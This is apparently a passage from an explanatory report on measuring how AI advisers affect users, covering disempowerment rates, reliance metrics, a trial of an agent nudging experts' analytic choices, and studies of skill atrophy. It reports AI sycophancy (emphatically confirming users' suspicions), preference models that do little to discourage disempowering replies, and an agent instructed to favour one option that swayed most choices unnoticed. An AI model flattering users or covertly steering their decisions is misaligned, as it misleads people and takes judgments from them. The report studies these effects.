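| Action distortion | The user hands many personal decisions to the AI | 0.01% to 0.1% | 0.018% |

Severe reality distortion potential occurred in about one conversation in 1,300. At that rate, a chatbot with 100 million conversations a day would have about 76,000 such conversations daily. Dividing the last two columns doesn't show how often severe potential becomes actual, because the last column also includes cases that began with moderate potential.

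The rates differed greatly by topic. About 8% of conversations on relationships and lifestyle had moderate or severe potential of some kind. The rate was about 5% for health and for society and culture, and below 1% for software development, which made up roughly 40% of all conversations. An average over all uses would therefore understate the risk for people who want personal advice.

Many of the worst cases were also far longer than six turns. In one group of conversations, users asked for romantic messages over 50 to 100 or more exchanges and sent what Claude wrote with little or no change. In another group, some users regretted messages Claude had drafted or coached them to send, and wrote things like "it wasn't me".

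Sharma and colleagues think their figures for actual disempowerment are probably too low. The study counted users only if they revealed the effect in the same conversation. It would miss someone who sends a message, loses a friend and never mentions it to Claude. It would also miss someone whose values shifted without their noticing, which may be why it found no actual distortion of value judgments.

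But classifier errors could also make the figures too high. A rate of 0.076% is about 1,140 conversations out of 1.5 million. If the classifier wrongly flagged one in 2,000 harmless conversations as severe, it would produce about 750 false alarms. More than 95% of the classifier's ratings were within one level of the human rating, but this is less reassuring for a count of severe cases, because a moderate case rated as severe would still be within one level. The paper warns against treating the rates as precise.

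The study also can't establish how well disempowerment potential predicts actual disempowerment. Researchers would have to look for regret and false beliefs in conversations with little or no potential as well, and compare the rates. Within the flagged conversations, signs of actual disempowerment were more common if the user was emotionally attached to the AI or treated it as an authority. This makes the ratings more credible, but the same model was used to detect all of these signs in the same text, so its errors could be correlated.

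Finally, Sharma and colleagues deliberately exclude some harms from their definition of disempowerment. They count a lost skill only if people need it to understand the world or to judge and act according to their values. Their example of a loss that doesn't count is someone who can no longer navigate by the stars but has GPS. Logs would be a poor way to find lost skills anyway, since they contain only what people do with the adviser's help.

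### Why users may like harmful advice

The most common cause of reality distortion potential in the logs was sycophancy, or telling users what they want to hear. A user would describe a suspicion, Claude would emphatically confirm it, and the user would then build on the confirmation. This happened more often than Claude inventing false information, which was rare.

Sycophancy is a particular problem for user ratings. Developers often train a preference model to predict which responses people will like, then train the chatbot to produce responses that this model scores highly. If people like to be agreed with, this process can reward agreement over accuracy.

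To see whether users like conversations with disempowerment potential, Sharma and colleagues analysed more than 500,000 conversations that Claude users had rated with a thumbs up or a thumbs down. Conversations with moderate or severe potential received a higher share of thumbs up than the average conversation. This was true of all three kinds of potential. (Such conversations also became more common in this data between late 2024 and late 2025, though a trend over time can't show that newer models caused the rise.)

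The ratings looked different when there were signs of actual disempowerment. Approval was far below average if users had acted against their values or adopted a judgment that wasn't their own, but still above average if they had come to believe something false. This is probably because people who regret a message know that something went wrong, while people who hold a false belief think it is true. User ratings may therefore be a reasonable proxy for harms that people notice, but misleading about other harms.

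The high ratings may have other explanations. Few people rate their conversations, and those who do may be unusual. People may also give a thumbs up because a conversation about a painful breakup was comforting, and might have rated more careful advice just as highly. The data cannot rule this out, because nobody knows how the same users would have rated a different response.

The researchers also tested whether a preference model favours disempowering responses. They wrote 360 prompts that invite such responses, generated 32 responses to each, and had the preference model pick the best from samples of increasing size. The share of disempowering responses among its picks barely changed as the samples grew, whereas it would have fallen if the model had scored them lower than other responses. So this preference model, which Anthropic had trained to be helpful, honest and harmless, did not favour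 disempowering responses as users appeared to, but it did little to discourage them.

None of this shows that sycophantic advice changes what people do. Myra Cheng and colleagues (2025) provide better evidence from real conflicts between people. According to Sharma and colleagues, that work found that people who interacted with a sycophantic model became less willing to repair the conflict. For example, someone who has argued with a sister might ask a chatbot who was right, read that the sister was unreasonable, and decide not to call her.

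This result connects a behaviour of the model to a change in its users, which most behavioural benchmarks do not do. However, the change is only in users' willingness to reconcile, and many people who feel stubborn after a conversation may still reconcile the next day. The result also does not show that a model with a worse sycophancy score on a benchmark does more damage to its users' relationships.

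Sycophantic advice can still be useful. Ariel and Laban point out that a model can praise a plan and still explain its fatal flaw. In one of their tests, 35.0% of responses were sycophantic, but only 7.5% replaced practical help with comfort. A benchmark that measured only one of these behaviours would therefore be a poor guide to the other.

### Testing whether a score predicts an outcome

A validation study would compare benchmark scores with what later happens to people. Suppose researchers want to know whether a sycophancy score predicts damage to relationships. They could proceed as follows:

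1. Build ten versions of an adviser from the same model, with instructions that make some more sycophantic than others. This keeps capability roughly constant.
2. Score each version on the benchmark before anyone uses it.
3. Recruit people who are in a real conflict with a friend or relative, and randomly assign each of them to one version or to a control group without an adviser.
4. A month later, ask both parties to the conflict whether they have made up. The interviewers should not know which version the person used.
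5. Check whether the versions with worse scores led to fewer repaired relationships.

The researchers should choose the outcome in advance, so that they can't search through many outcomes for one that happens to fit the score.

In a hypothetical study, the versions are sycophantic in 10% to 70% of test conversations. With the least sycophantic version, 52% of users make up with the other person. This share falls by 2 percentage points for every 10-point increase in sycophancy, to 40% with the most sycophantic version. With 300 users per version, chance would typically move each share by about 3 points, so the researchers could probably detect the overall trend but not the difference between two neighbouring versions.

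The next step is to test the trend on another adviser. For one that is sycophantic in 50% of test conversations, the trend implies a repair rate of 44%. If the actual rate is close to that, and the trend also holds for advisers built from other companies' models, developers could use the score as a warning sign without running the study each time. They would still have to repeat the study occasionally, because models change and people may learn to discount flattery.

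Comparing existing conversations would be much cheaper than random assignment, but people who demand agreement tend to get more of it, and they may have been less likely to apologise in the first place.

The control group shows whether using an adviser is better or worse than having none. All ten versions might help people to make up, in which case even the most sycophantic one would be better than no adviser. Or all ten might do harm, in which case a good score would only mean that a version did less harm than the others.

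The same design would work for other behaviours, though the outcome measured would differ for each. Sturgeon and colleagues suggest randomised trials in education to study the effects of models encouraging learning. Some students could use a high-scoring adviser for a term and others a low-scoring one, and then all take a test without an adviser.

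## Reliance: measuring when people follow advice

Advice does little harm or good if nobody follows it. Before looking for effects that take months to appear, researchers can therefore measure reliance, the extent to which a person's judgment or decision depends on the advice.

Underreliance, the opposite of overreliance, means rejecting advice that is right or that the person had good reason to accept. Reliance is appropriate when the person makes neither error.

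Both terms depend on whether the advice was right and on what the person had reason to believe, and these can conflict. Suppose a forecast that is right 95% of the time predicts a dry day, so a walker leaves her coat at home and gets soaked. The advice was wrong, but she had no good reason to reject it. Experiments mostly score whether the advice was right, because looking up the right answer is easier than reconstructing what each participant had reason to believe.

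Trust is an attitude, the expectation that an adviser will serve the person well, whereas reliance is a behavior. A nurse may follow software she distrusts because overriding it means filling in a form, and a patient who trusts a chatbot may still ignore its advice on diet. A questionnaire about trust is therefore at best a proxy measure of reliance.

### Counting right and wrong advice

In the most informative design, a person answers a question, sees the advice and then gives a final answer. Some real products work in this order. Wolczynski and colleagues mention ClearRead Xray, which gives radiologists its advice after a physician has made a first reading.

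If the advice matches the first answer, the case says little about reliance, because the person would probably have given that answer anyway. The two basic measures use only the cases in which they differ:

overreliance rate = switches to wrong advice ÷ cases where wrong advice contradicts a right first answer

underreliance rate = refusals of right advice ÷ cases where right advice contradicts a wrong first answer

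Suppose two doctors each make 100 yes-or-no diagnoses. The adviser disagrees with each doctor in 40 cases and is right in 30 of them.

| | Follows right advice | Follows wrong advice | Underreliance rate | Overreliance rate | Net gain in correct diagnoses |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Doctor A | 24 of 30 | 6 of 10 | 20% | 60% | 18 |
| Doctor B | 29 of 30 | 1 of 10 | 3% | 10% | 28 |

Both doctors follow the advice in 30 of the 40 disagreements, so reporting only how often they followed it would show no difference between them. Reporting only one of the two rates would also mislead, because someone who accepts everything has an underreliance rate of zero.

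The rates also depend on the cases. People catch absurd errors more easily than subtle ones, and Wolczynski and colleagues cite evidence that people's willingness to accept advice varies with their own confidence and the AI's reported confidence. An overreliance rate of 60% therefore describes how a doctor responds to a particular adviser and a particular set of errors.

Many chatbot users never form an answer of their own before seeing the advice, and asking them for one could make them more attached to it. Researchers can avoid asking by comparing people who get advice with a control group that doesn't, but then they can't tell which individuals changed their answers because of the advice.

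Oktar and colleagues point out that over- and underreliance are harder to define when a person and an AI system reason together over many exchanges. After an hour of discussion, there may be no single piece of advice to accept or reject. They suggest analysing the saved conversation to see how much and what kind of thinking each side contributed.

### Weight of advice

For numerical estimates, researchers can measure how far a person moves towards the advice:

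weight of advice = (final estimate − first estimate) ÷ (advice − first estimate)

A manager thinks a project will take 40 days. The adviser's estimate is 60, and she settles on 55. Her weight of advice is (55 − 40) ÷ (60 − 40) = 15 ÷ 20 = 0.75, so she moved three quarters of the way to the adviser's estimate. A weight of 0 would mean she ignored the advice, and a weight of 1 would mean she adopted it completely.

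Whether 0.75 was too much or too little depends on something the formula leaves out:

| Actual duration | Error of first estimate | Error of final estimate | Weight that would have been exactly right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60 days | 20 | 5 | 1 |
| 50 days | 10 | 5 | 0.5 |
| 40 days | 0 | 15 | 0 |

The manager could not have known the actual duration, so a fairer standard is how accurate she and the adviser usually are. If their errors are independent and neither consistently guesses too high or too low, the weight that minimises her expected squared error is:

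best weight = s² ÷ (s² + a²)

Here s is the typical size (standard deviation) of her errors, and a is the typical size of the adviser's. If they are equally accurate, the best weight is 0.5. If the adviser's errors are typically half the size of hers, the best weight is 0.8. A weight of 0.75 would be right if the adviser's errors were typically about 58% as large as hers. If she and the adviser drew on the same faulty source, their errors would not be independent and the formula would no longer hold.

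The measure is also undefined when the advice equals the first estimate, and erratic when the two are close. A manager who first estimates 59, is advised 60 and then answers 62 has a weight of 3. An average can also hide large differences between people, since three managers who adopt the advice entirely and one who ignores it average 0.75 as well. And some people would revise their estimate on a second look without any advice, so a careful study includes a group that answers twice without receiving any.

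In older research, people gave advice too little weight. They typically moved only about a third of the way towards an adviser's answer, when averaging it with their own would have been more accurate (summarised in Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro, 2026, *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"*).

Underreliance still occurs. University of Milano-Bicocca's *AI gives us access to plenty of advice* (2026) describes a study in *Communications Psychology* in which decision-makers gave too much weight to their own judgment, even when the researchers told them how good they and the adviser were. They fell furthest short of the best possible performance when they had the best advisers. One explanation is that people accept that an adviser knows more on average but keep finding reasons to treat the current case as an exception.

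### Five experiments on saying "I don't know"

A person who is unsure can also decline to answer, and neither weight of advice nor the two rates capture this. Marcoccia and colleagues studied it in five experiments with 3,132 participants. Everyone got the same six questions about visual details in films, such as the colour of the turtle in the animated *Momo*, and could decline any of them. Some participants had access to answers from an AI model, Step 3.5 Flash, which was almost always wrong on these questions.

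In the first experiment, people without AI declined to answer 36% of the questions, while those who could consult the model declined only 6%. The model had failed to respond to about a tenth of requests, so the second experiment used stored answers, and the gap widened to 44% without AI and 3% with it.

The remaining three experiments tested whether money would make people more careful. Half the participants earned 10 cents for each correct answer, lost 10 cents for each wrong one and got nothing for declining to answer. The fourth experiment reminded them of this rule at every question. The fifth did too, and also displayed the AI's answer automatically, as a search engine does when it puts an AI summary above its results.

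| Experiment | Money at stake | Declined, without AI | Declined, with AI | Correct, without AI | Correct, with AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Third | No | 17% | 1% | 28% | 10% |
| Third | Yes | 21% | 2% | 33% | 17% |
| Fourth | No | 32% | 2% | 28% | 11% |
| Fourth | Yes | 41% | 8% | 27% | 16% |
| Fifth | No | 35% | 1% | 27% | 7% |
| Fifth | Yes | 39% | 7% | 27% | 14% |

Across these three experiments, people without money at stake got 27.5% of the questions right on their own and 9.2% right with AI. They answered more questions with AI but got fewer right, so some people must have given up right answers, or never reached them, because the AI offered a wrong one.

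People with AI were also much more confident. Only the third experiment measured confidence. When no money was at stake, people with AI rated their confidence at 75.9 out of 100 on average, compared with 29.6 for people without it.

Putting money at stake helped somewhat. It reduced the average number of requests for AI advice from 5.44 to 4.93 out of six in the third experiment, and from 5.27 to 4.53 in the fourth. In all three experiments, people with AI gave more correct answers when money was at stake. Money had less effect on how often people declined, raising the rate modestly or not at all, while AI lowered it sharply in every case. Marcoccia and colleagues had predicted that money would make people decline more often and that access to AI would weaken this effect, but they found no clear sign of the weakening.

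Under this payment rule, answering pays on average only if the answer is more than 50% likely to be right. The rates in the fourth experiment imply that people with AI lost about 36 cents each over the six questions, compared with about 3 cents for people without it. But people with AI and money at stake in the third experiment rated their confidence at 73.5 on average. If they believed that, answering was a sensible choice, and their mistake was being so confident.

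The results look a lot like copying. Someone who copied every AI suggestion would score about 11%, because two of the 18 stored AI answers match answers the researchers accepted as correct (a green turtle and a white football shirt). People with AI scored between 7% and 11% when no money was at stake.

This seems far from the usual shift of a third of the way towards the advice, but the comparison is loose because people in many older studies already had a reasonable estimate of their own. Someone with no idea what colour the turtle is has little to weigh against the AI's answer.

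### Why make all the advice wrong?

Following advice is usually sensible. If the AI had been right most of the time, a fall in "I don't know" answers could have meant that people now knew more. Marcoccia and colleagues ruled out this explanation by choosing questions on which the model almost always failed.

However, the design cannot show that the participants were unreasonable. Nobody told them the advice was bad, and most people's experience with chatbots suggests that a confident answer about a film is probably right. When the researchers put the same questions to GPT-5.5, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.5 Flash, all three failed on the hardest one but were often right on the others. Had the advice come from one of those models, accepting it in the same way would have raised many participants' scores.

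For the same reason, the experiments do not estimate how much harm overreliance causes in ordinary use. That harm depends on how often advisers are wrong, which the researchers fixed at nearly 100%. They also cannot measure underreliance, because participants received almost no correct advice to reject. Marcoccia and colleagues acknowledge that nobody has tested whether people stop saying "I don't know" to the same degree when the advice is usually correct.

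A study that mixed right and wrong advice could measure how often people follow wrong advice and how often they reject right advice, but a high overreliance rate would not always mean that people had used the advice badly. Suppose an adviser is right on 16 of 20 questions and participants cannot spot the four wrong answers. Their best policy is to follow it every time, which gives them an overreliance rate of 100% and a score of 80%. To find out whether people rely on advice appropriately, researchers have to include errors that participants could catch, either from what they already know or by checking quickly. They also need more participants, because each person sees only a few wrong answers.

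Giving people only wrong advice is a good way to test what happens when an adviser fails, but the results are weak evidence that people would be better off without one.

### Decisions with no correct answer

People also ask advisers which job to take or which research method to use, and these questions often have no correct answer. In *Who's Aligned to Whom?*, Herdagdelen, Joren and Tamkin point out that the usual definitions of over- and underreliance assume a correct answer exists. Their 2026 trial measured influence without needing a correct answer.

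The participants were 50 practitioners of causal inference, the branch of statistics that estimates what causes what. Each spent about an hour analysing data for a fictional farming cooperative that wanted to know whether to expand or discontinue an advisory service for its farms. They worked with Claude Code, an AI agent that writes and runs code. The agent did much of the work, but it was an adviser on the judgment calls, because the participants made those.

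The analysis involved four such choices, each with two defensible options. *AI advice and expert judgment* (Turner, 2026) describes several of them. For example, participants could measure productivity as crop yield per hectare or as yield relative to operating costs. They could compare farms' results after adjusting for other differences, or compare how the results changed over time.

A coin flip decided which option the agent would favour for each choice, without the participants' knowledge. According to KIberblick's German news report *Fachleute folgen dem Agenten, ohne es zu merken* (2026), the agent's hidden instructions also required it to stay honest, leave the data unaltered and switch options if the data clearly favoured the other one.

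Participants chose the option that the agent favoured 86% of the time. A coin flip decided which option the agent favoured, so the figure would have been 50% if its advice had no effect. The probability of choosing a given option rose from about 14% when the agent opposed it to about 86% when the agent favoured it, a difference of 72 percentage points. If nobody chose an option just to defy the agent, about 72 of every 100 choices would have gone the other way had the coin landed differently.

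The agent also had a lean on the final recommendation, but its direct effects there were less certain. Herdagdelen and colleagues estimated an effect of 17 points on the recommendation itself and 23 points on whether people recommended something that conflicted with their own estimate, and either could be due to chance. But the four earlier choices shaped the numbers behind the recommendation. In an exploratory analysis, the leans on those choices alone correctly predicted 82% of the recommendations, whereas always guessing the more common one would have been right 61% of the time.

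Afterwards, participants correctly recalled most of their choices. More than half gave themselves more credit than the agent when asked whose recommendation it was. When they explained their choices, 77% repeated the agent's arguments, sometimes almost word for word, but only 15% mentioned the agent in any answer.

This is weaker evidence of self-deception than it may seem, because a participant who is asked why she measured yield per hectare will give the reason and may see no need to add where she heard it. Still, people's accounts of their own reasons are often unreliable. The Transmitter describes an experiment in which professional estate agents valued properties after seeing manipulated listing prices. The prices swayed the agents as much as they swayed students, but the agents largely denied being influenced, while the students admitted it. An organisation that wants to know how much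 its analysts rely on AI should therefore not depend on asking them.

The trial was small, and KIberblick notes that the researchers registered their analysis plan only after the first 17 participants had started. The participants also weren't accountable to real farmers. Most importantly, the agent had instructions to argue for one side. The trial shows how much an agent can influence people when it favors one option, but an ordinary agent might do so less often or present both options. Even so, the 72-point effect is so large that these limits are unlikely to explain all of it.

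Neither expertise nor trust in AI reliably changed the size of the effect, according to IT之家's *AI悄悄“带偏”专家* (2026), a Chinese news report on the trial. The trial had only 50 participants, so it could have missed a moderate difference. Expertise was more protective in Iqbal's *Impact of Expertise and Trust on AI-assisted Work* (2026), in which 20 professionals used an AI agent for a data-science hiring test. People who delegated more finished more of the test but were more likely to produce invalid solutions. Experts more often broke the task into parts and checked the agent's work, though they finished less of the test. The two results are compatible, because expertise helps people recognise an invalid solution but may offer little protection when both options are valid.

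### When is deference reasonable?

The case for deferring to the agent is stronger than it looks from the 86% figure. IT之家 reports that 6% of analyses done with AI had serious flaws in method or code, compared with 55% of those done without it, and that the median time was 65 minutes with AI and 90 without. Even if other differences between the groups explain part of this gap, a cooperative would probably prefer a sound analysis that leans arbitrarily toward one conclusion to a flawed analysis that doesn't.

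If two options really are equally good, following the agent also costs the individual nothing. An analyst could flip a coin herself.

Deference is harder to defend when the options reflect different values. Farms that produce more food from their land score better on yield per hectare, while farms that spend less score better on yield relative to costs. The cooperative's members should decide which matters more, since statistical skill does not settle it. An analyst who adopts the agent's preference may make that decision for them without noticing. She would do better to report the results under both measures, which an agent can calculate in minutes.

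What she knows about the advice also matters. She might reasonably follow an agent that favours an option because of long experience with similar data. In the trial, a coin flip determined the agent's preference, and the same agent would have argued just as readily for the other option. Its arguments were honest, but hearing the arguments for only one side is a poor way to choose between two good options. If many analysts use an agent with the same lean, their agreement can be mistaken for independent confirmation.

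Even deference that is reasonable every time can have a cost, since people may lose skills that they stop using.

### Persuaded or just going along?

Anthropic's *How AI agents shape experts' judgment calls* (2026) describes the common assumption that experts who hand work to an agent still make the decisions that matter. Whether the trial contradicts this depends partly on why people followed the agent. Someone who weighed its arguments and found them convincing made a judgment, though on one-sided evidence, while someone who agreed because it was easier mostly left the judgment to the agent. Herdagdelen and colleagues could not tell these cases apart. A person who repeats the agent's arguments could fit either case, because people can also adopt a reason after making a choice.

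Researchers could distinguish people who weigh the agent's arguments from people who simply go along with it by varying whether the agent gives reasons. Half the participants would see its preference with arguments, and half would see only the preference. If the preference alone shifted choices by 60 points and the preference with arguments shifted them by 72, the arguments would account for only 12 points. This would suggest that most people were going along, although some might assume that the agent had good reasons it had not stated. Researchers could also replace a strong argument with a weak one, which people who weigh arguments should follow less often.

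Some people may agree with a coding agent to save time, since disagreeing may mean waiting for it to redo its work. This needs a separate test in which the agent prepares the code for both options in advance. If participants then choose the option it favors much less often, convenience was part of the reason they agreed.

A follow-up without the agent would show how much of its effect lasts. Suppose the practitioners analyse similar data for another cooperative six weeks later. If 60% of those whose agent had favoured yield per hectare choose it, compared with 35% of the others, 25 of the original 72 percentage points remain. People who were persuaded should be more likely to make the same choice again and to defend it against a good counterargument. But habit could also produce a lasting effect, and people who were persuaded might have forgotten the argument.

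It would also help to record what people think before the agent gives its view, since most chatbot conversations lack this baseline. The researchers suggest that agents could ask for the user's position first, or present the best arguments for both sides. Asking first may not protect users much, though. Among participants who had already taken a side, the probability of switching was 53 percentage points higher when the agent disagreed with them than when it agreed.

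## Atrophy: measuring what people can do without the adviser

People who follow an adviser sensibly can still suffer atrophy, meaning that they can do less unaided than if they had never used it. Researchers measure it as a difference between groups:

effect on unaided ability = average unaided score of adviser group − average unaided score of control group

A negative effect is atrophy.

### Delegating, never learning and giving up

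People can hand over a task without losing the skill to do it. A manager who has a chatbot write all her reports may still write well, but nobody can tell from the reports. Conversation logs have the same limitation. *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* (Fan, 2026) describes an Anthropic analysis of 574,740 student conversations that classed nearly half as "direct", meaning the student gave an instruction and took the output with little further engagement. It is unknown whether those students learned less as a result.

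The definition covers people who never acquire a skill because the adviser did the work they would have learned from. This differs from losing a skill, although both produce a negative effect. An experienced translator who has grown rusty may recover with a few weeks of practice, while a student who never learned the grammar has no earlier skill to recover. To tell these cases apart, researchers need to know what people could do before they started using the adviser.

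People may also keep a skill but become less willing to persist with hard problems. On a test that counts skipped questions as wrong, giving up looks the same as not knowing. Researchers can record skips separately, or pay some participants for correct answers. If payment closes the gap in scores, the gap was mostly due to people being less willing to persist.

### Which lost skills matter?

A ship's officer who has relied on satellite positioning for twenty years may no longer be able to navigate by the stars. Whether this atrophy is harmful depends on how often the satellite signal fails, what else the crew could use, and how serious a mistake would be. A ferry crew within sight of land hardly needs the skill. In mid-ocean it might matter a great deal once in a decade, but even there it may be enough if one officer on board has kept it up.

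An officer usually notices when the receiver loses its signal. But a chatbot's wrong answer can look just like a right one, so its users need some skill to recognise when to stop relying on it. Losing the ability to check an adviser therefore seems worse than losing the ability to do everything it does.

Some skills also matter because others build on them. Liu, Christian and colleagues (2026), in *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance*, point out that people could leave fractions to a calculator but need to understand them to learn algebra.

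Other skills may be valuable in themselves. Landes, Voinea and Uszkai (2024), in *Rage against the authority machines*, argue that map reading is valuable only for what it achieves, whereas moral judgment is part of being human, and no gain in other skills could make up for its loss. If they are right, someone who always asks a chatbot what is fair loses something even if the answers are excellent. An evaluator can measure the decline in people's moral judgment without deciding whether that skill is valuable in itself.

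### How an unaided test works

The core design has six steps:

1. Everyone takes a pretest without the adviser.
2. Researchers randomly assign people to practise with the adviser or without it.
3. Both groups practise on the same tasks for the same time.
4. The researchers remove the adviser.
5. Everyone takes an unaided test with new questions.
6. Everyone takes another unaided test weeks later, preferably without warning, so that nobody prepares for it.

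Suppose 200 trainee pharmacists learn to spot dangerous drug combinations from 50 practice cases. Each trainee's ability starts at 40% and rises by half a percentage point with every case they work through. The control group works through all 50. Trainees with the adviser work through 30 and copy its answer, which is always right, on the other 20.

| | With adviser | Control group | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
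| Pretest | 40% | 40% | 0 |
| Practice cases | 68% | 52% | +16 |
| Unaided test | 55% | 65% | −10 |
| Retest a month later | 50% | 58% | −8 |

The adviser raises practice scores because the copied answers are right, but it lowers test scores because the trainees learn nothing from copying. An evaluator who saw only the practice scores would recommend the adviser, and so would one without a control group, because the trainees who used it improved by 15 points.

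Learning researchers have long distinguished performance during practice from lasting learning. Fan cites their finding that learning often lasts longer when practice feels harder. An adviser that makes practice easier may therefore prevent some of that learning.

The effect can also be positive. If the adviser explained the cases so well that each of the 30 added more than 0.83 points instead of 0.5, its users would overtake the control group despite copying the rest. Whether the effect is positive or negative depends on how much the adviser improves the work people still do and how much work it takes away, and experiments have found both.

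### A field experiment in mathematics classes

Hamsa Bastani and colleagues (2024), in *Generative AI Without Guardrails Can Harm Learning*, ran an experiment with nearly a thousand high-school students in Turkey. Some practised mathematics in the ordinary way. Others used GPT Base, which worked much like standard ChatGPT and could give full solutions, or GPT Tutor, which offered hints designed by teachers and was meant to withhold the answer. All of them then sat an exam without AI. Tsipursky (2026), in *When AI Builds Skill, and When It Erodes It*, summarises the results:

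| | Practice score, relative to control | Unaided exam score, relative to control |
|---|---|---|
| GPT Base | 48% higher | 17% lower |
| GPT Tutor | 127% higher | No significant difference |

These are percentages of the control group's score. If the control group had averaged 50 out of 100 on the exam, a score 17% lower would be about 41.5.

Both tutors ran on GPT-4, so a capability benchmark of the underlying model would have given them the same score. The instructions given to the model seem to have made the difference. This is good news for developers, because instructions are easy to change. But students with GPT Tutor did far better than the control group during practice and no better in the exam, so the tutor avoided a loss without producing a detectable gain.

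The students misjudged how the tools had affected their learning. According to PsyPost, those with GPT Base felt they had learned as much as their classmates, and those with GPT Tutor believed they had done significantly better. A survey of users would therefore have missed the loss with GPT Base and suggested a gain with GPT Tutor that the exam did not show.

The experiment measured short-term learning. Strömberg, Lei and Wu (2026) note in *The Generative AI Learning Penalty* that the loss appeared within the same 90-minute session as the practice. The tutor was preloaded with the exercises, which made it unusually easy to get solutions from it.

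### Three trials on persistence

Liu and colleagues ran three randomised trials with 1,222 participants in total. In the first, people worked on 12 fraction problems with or without an AI assistant, and then everyone worked on 3 more without AI. Those who had used AI solved fewer of the final problems and skipped more.

In this design, only the AI group lost anything before the test, so its members may have done worse because of the sudden change. There was also no pretest, so the researchers could not check whether the people who stayed in each group had started out equally able.

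The second trial, with 667 people, addressed both. Everyone began with three pretest problems. The control group also had a sidebar, which showed worked examples that both groups had already seen and disappeared before the test, as the assistant did. More people in the AI group than in the control group had failed at least one pretest problem, so the researchers repeated the analysis with only those who had solved all three, about 140 in each group. The gap in solve rates remained.

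The third trial used reading comprehension instead of fractions. Participants answered five questions with or without GPT-5, then three without it, and the session took about 13 minutes.

| Trial | Solved, control | Solved, after AI | Skipped, control | Skipped, after AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Second, people who passed the whole pretest | 85% | 78% | 5% | 7% |
| Third | 89% | 76% | 1% | 8% |

The evidence for worse performance is stronger than the evidence for lower persistence. The difference in skipping was significant in the third trial, but in the second it could easily be due to chance. If all the extra skipped problems would otherwise have been solved, skipping would explain 2 points of the 7-point gap in the second trial and 7 points of the 13-point gap in the third, and the rest must come from wrong answers.

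Participants also had little reason to persist, because their pay did not depend on getting answers right. Many people would skip a tedious fraction problem after watching a chatbot solve eleven of them in seconds. Liu and colleagues suggest that instant answers are part of the mechanism because they change people's sense of how long a task should take, which makes working alone feel harder than before. The study does not show whether the same people would give up sooner on something they cared about.

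These participants probably did not lose a skill. Thirteen minutes is too short a time to forget how to read, and five practice questions are too few to have taught the control group much. A temporary drop in effort or concentration seems more likely, at least in the reading trial. With fractions, the control group may also have benefited from more practice.

In the second trial, people who asked the AI for answers did worse on the test than both those who asked for hints and the control group. But participants chose how to use the AI, and those who asked for answers may have cared less about the task to begin with.

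### Programmers, endoscopists and support agents

Studies of adults at work are scarcer, and their results are just as mixed. Shen and Tamkin (2026), in *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, randomly assigned software developers (52, according to DAIR.AI's summary) to learn a new programming library with or without AI. On a quiz afterwards, those who had used AI averaged 50%, compared with 67% for the others, according to Anthropic. The gap was largest on debugging, the skill people most need to check an AI system's code. On average, the AI group learned less without finishing significantly faster.

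In a comment that InfoQ (2026) quotes, Tom Smykowski correctly objected that the trial concerns "learning things that are new to you" and not programming in general. The developers failed to learn something new, and they may have been as good at ordinary programming as ever. But programmers have to learn new libraries throughout their careers, so a lasting drop in how much they learn could still leave them far behind.

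An established skill takes time to lose, so researchers can't easily observe the loss in a laboratory. The most direct evidence comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor examines the bowel with a camera. In 2025 Budzyń and colleagues published an observational study from several centres on the risk that endoscopists lose skill after exposure to AI, and Liu and colleagues cite it as grounds for concern about deskilling. Because the study was observational, other changes in the doctors' work or in their patients could explain any difference in performance. The AI used in colonoscopy also differs a good deal from a chatbot that discusses a case. Still, the study followed trained doctors doing their real work, which makes it more relevant to a hospital than any quiz. A stronger study would randomly assign some endoscopists to keep working without AI, if enough agreed, and then compare how many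 growths the two groups find with the AI off.

Some workers seem to keep what they learn from AI. Tsipursky describes a study of 5,172 customer-support agents whose employer introduced an assistant that suggested replies during live chats. The assistant raised the number of issues they resolved per hour by 15% on average, with the largest gains among newer and less skilled agents. When it went down, agents who had been using it kept part of the improvement. These outages served as unaided tests that nobody could prepare for. However, outages are short and may fall at unusual times, and agents who remember a good phrase have not necessarily become better at solving new problems.

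Experience may also matter, but not in a consistent direction. Contractor and Reyes (2026), in *Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI*, cite a study of patent lawyers in which an AI drafting assistant improved the later unaided work of senior lawyers but not of junior ones. They also cite another study in which adults with less education kept some of their gains on a follow-up task without AI.

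### An experiment in which AI users learned more

Contractor and Reyes found a positive effect. They gave 211 undergraduates at Middlebury College up to 35 minutes to study an unfamiliar topic, such as gene editing, and write an essay about it. They randomly chose which students could use AI, and about 70% of those students did. All 211 then took a short test without AI. About a week later, they returned for an unannounced second test and essay, both without AI.

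The control group scored 56.3% on the first test, and students with access to AI scored 7.2 points higher (0.28 standard deviations). A week later, the control group scored 50.0%, and the AI group was still 3.9 points ahead (0.21 standard deviations).

Both numbers are somewhat uncertain. The later gain could be due to chance (p = 0.068). The first gain may be too high, because more students in the AI group admitted to breaking the rules of the test, and leaving those students out reduces the effect from 0.28 to 0.15. But nobody broke the rules in the second session, and the students' unaided essays were somewhat better too. The experiment is decent evidence that AI did not harm these students' learning and probably helped it.

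A research assistant also read the students' conversations with ChatGPT. Most of those who used AI had it explain things, and they were still ahead of the control group on the test a week later. Only 9% had it write for them. Their first essays received much higher marks than the control group's, but this advantage disappeared when they wrote alone. This fits the idea that people learn little from copying, but the 9% is probably only six or seven students.

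### Why the results differ

One reason is that AI users in these studies did different amounts of the work themselves. Contractor and Reyes found six experiments in which researchers steered some learners towards doing more of the thinking, for example by using a tutor that withholds answers or requiring them to take notes. In four, those learners did better on later tests than people who used the same AI without such steering. In another, learners with a scaffolded tutor did no better than those with ChatGPT. In the sixth, written guidance led students to paste fewer questions into the AI but didn't raise their exam scores.

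The best explanation available is that people's own thinking makes the difference. This is plausible because it fits most of the results and what is known about practice, but it is still partly a guess because researchers have randomised the type of assistance and not the thinking. Fan distinguishes the assistance that researchers assign from the work that people actually do. One student can click through hints without thinking, and another can take a full solution and check every line.

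How much people learn with AI also depends on how long they work. The students at Middlebury had a fixed period and used nearly all of it, with or without AI. Those with AI spent less time writing and more time reading and searching. At home, people can use AI to finish early. If a student finishes an hour of homework in forty minutes and spends the rest on football, she may learn less overall even if AI helps her learn more per minute.

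The tests also measured different things. At Middlebury, students had to know facts and concepts, which chatbots explain well. In the mathematics and programming experiments, participants had to carry out a procedure or find an error, which people mostly learn by doing. An adviser could easily improve a doctor's knowledge of a disease while weakening her ability to diagnose it from a vague description.

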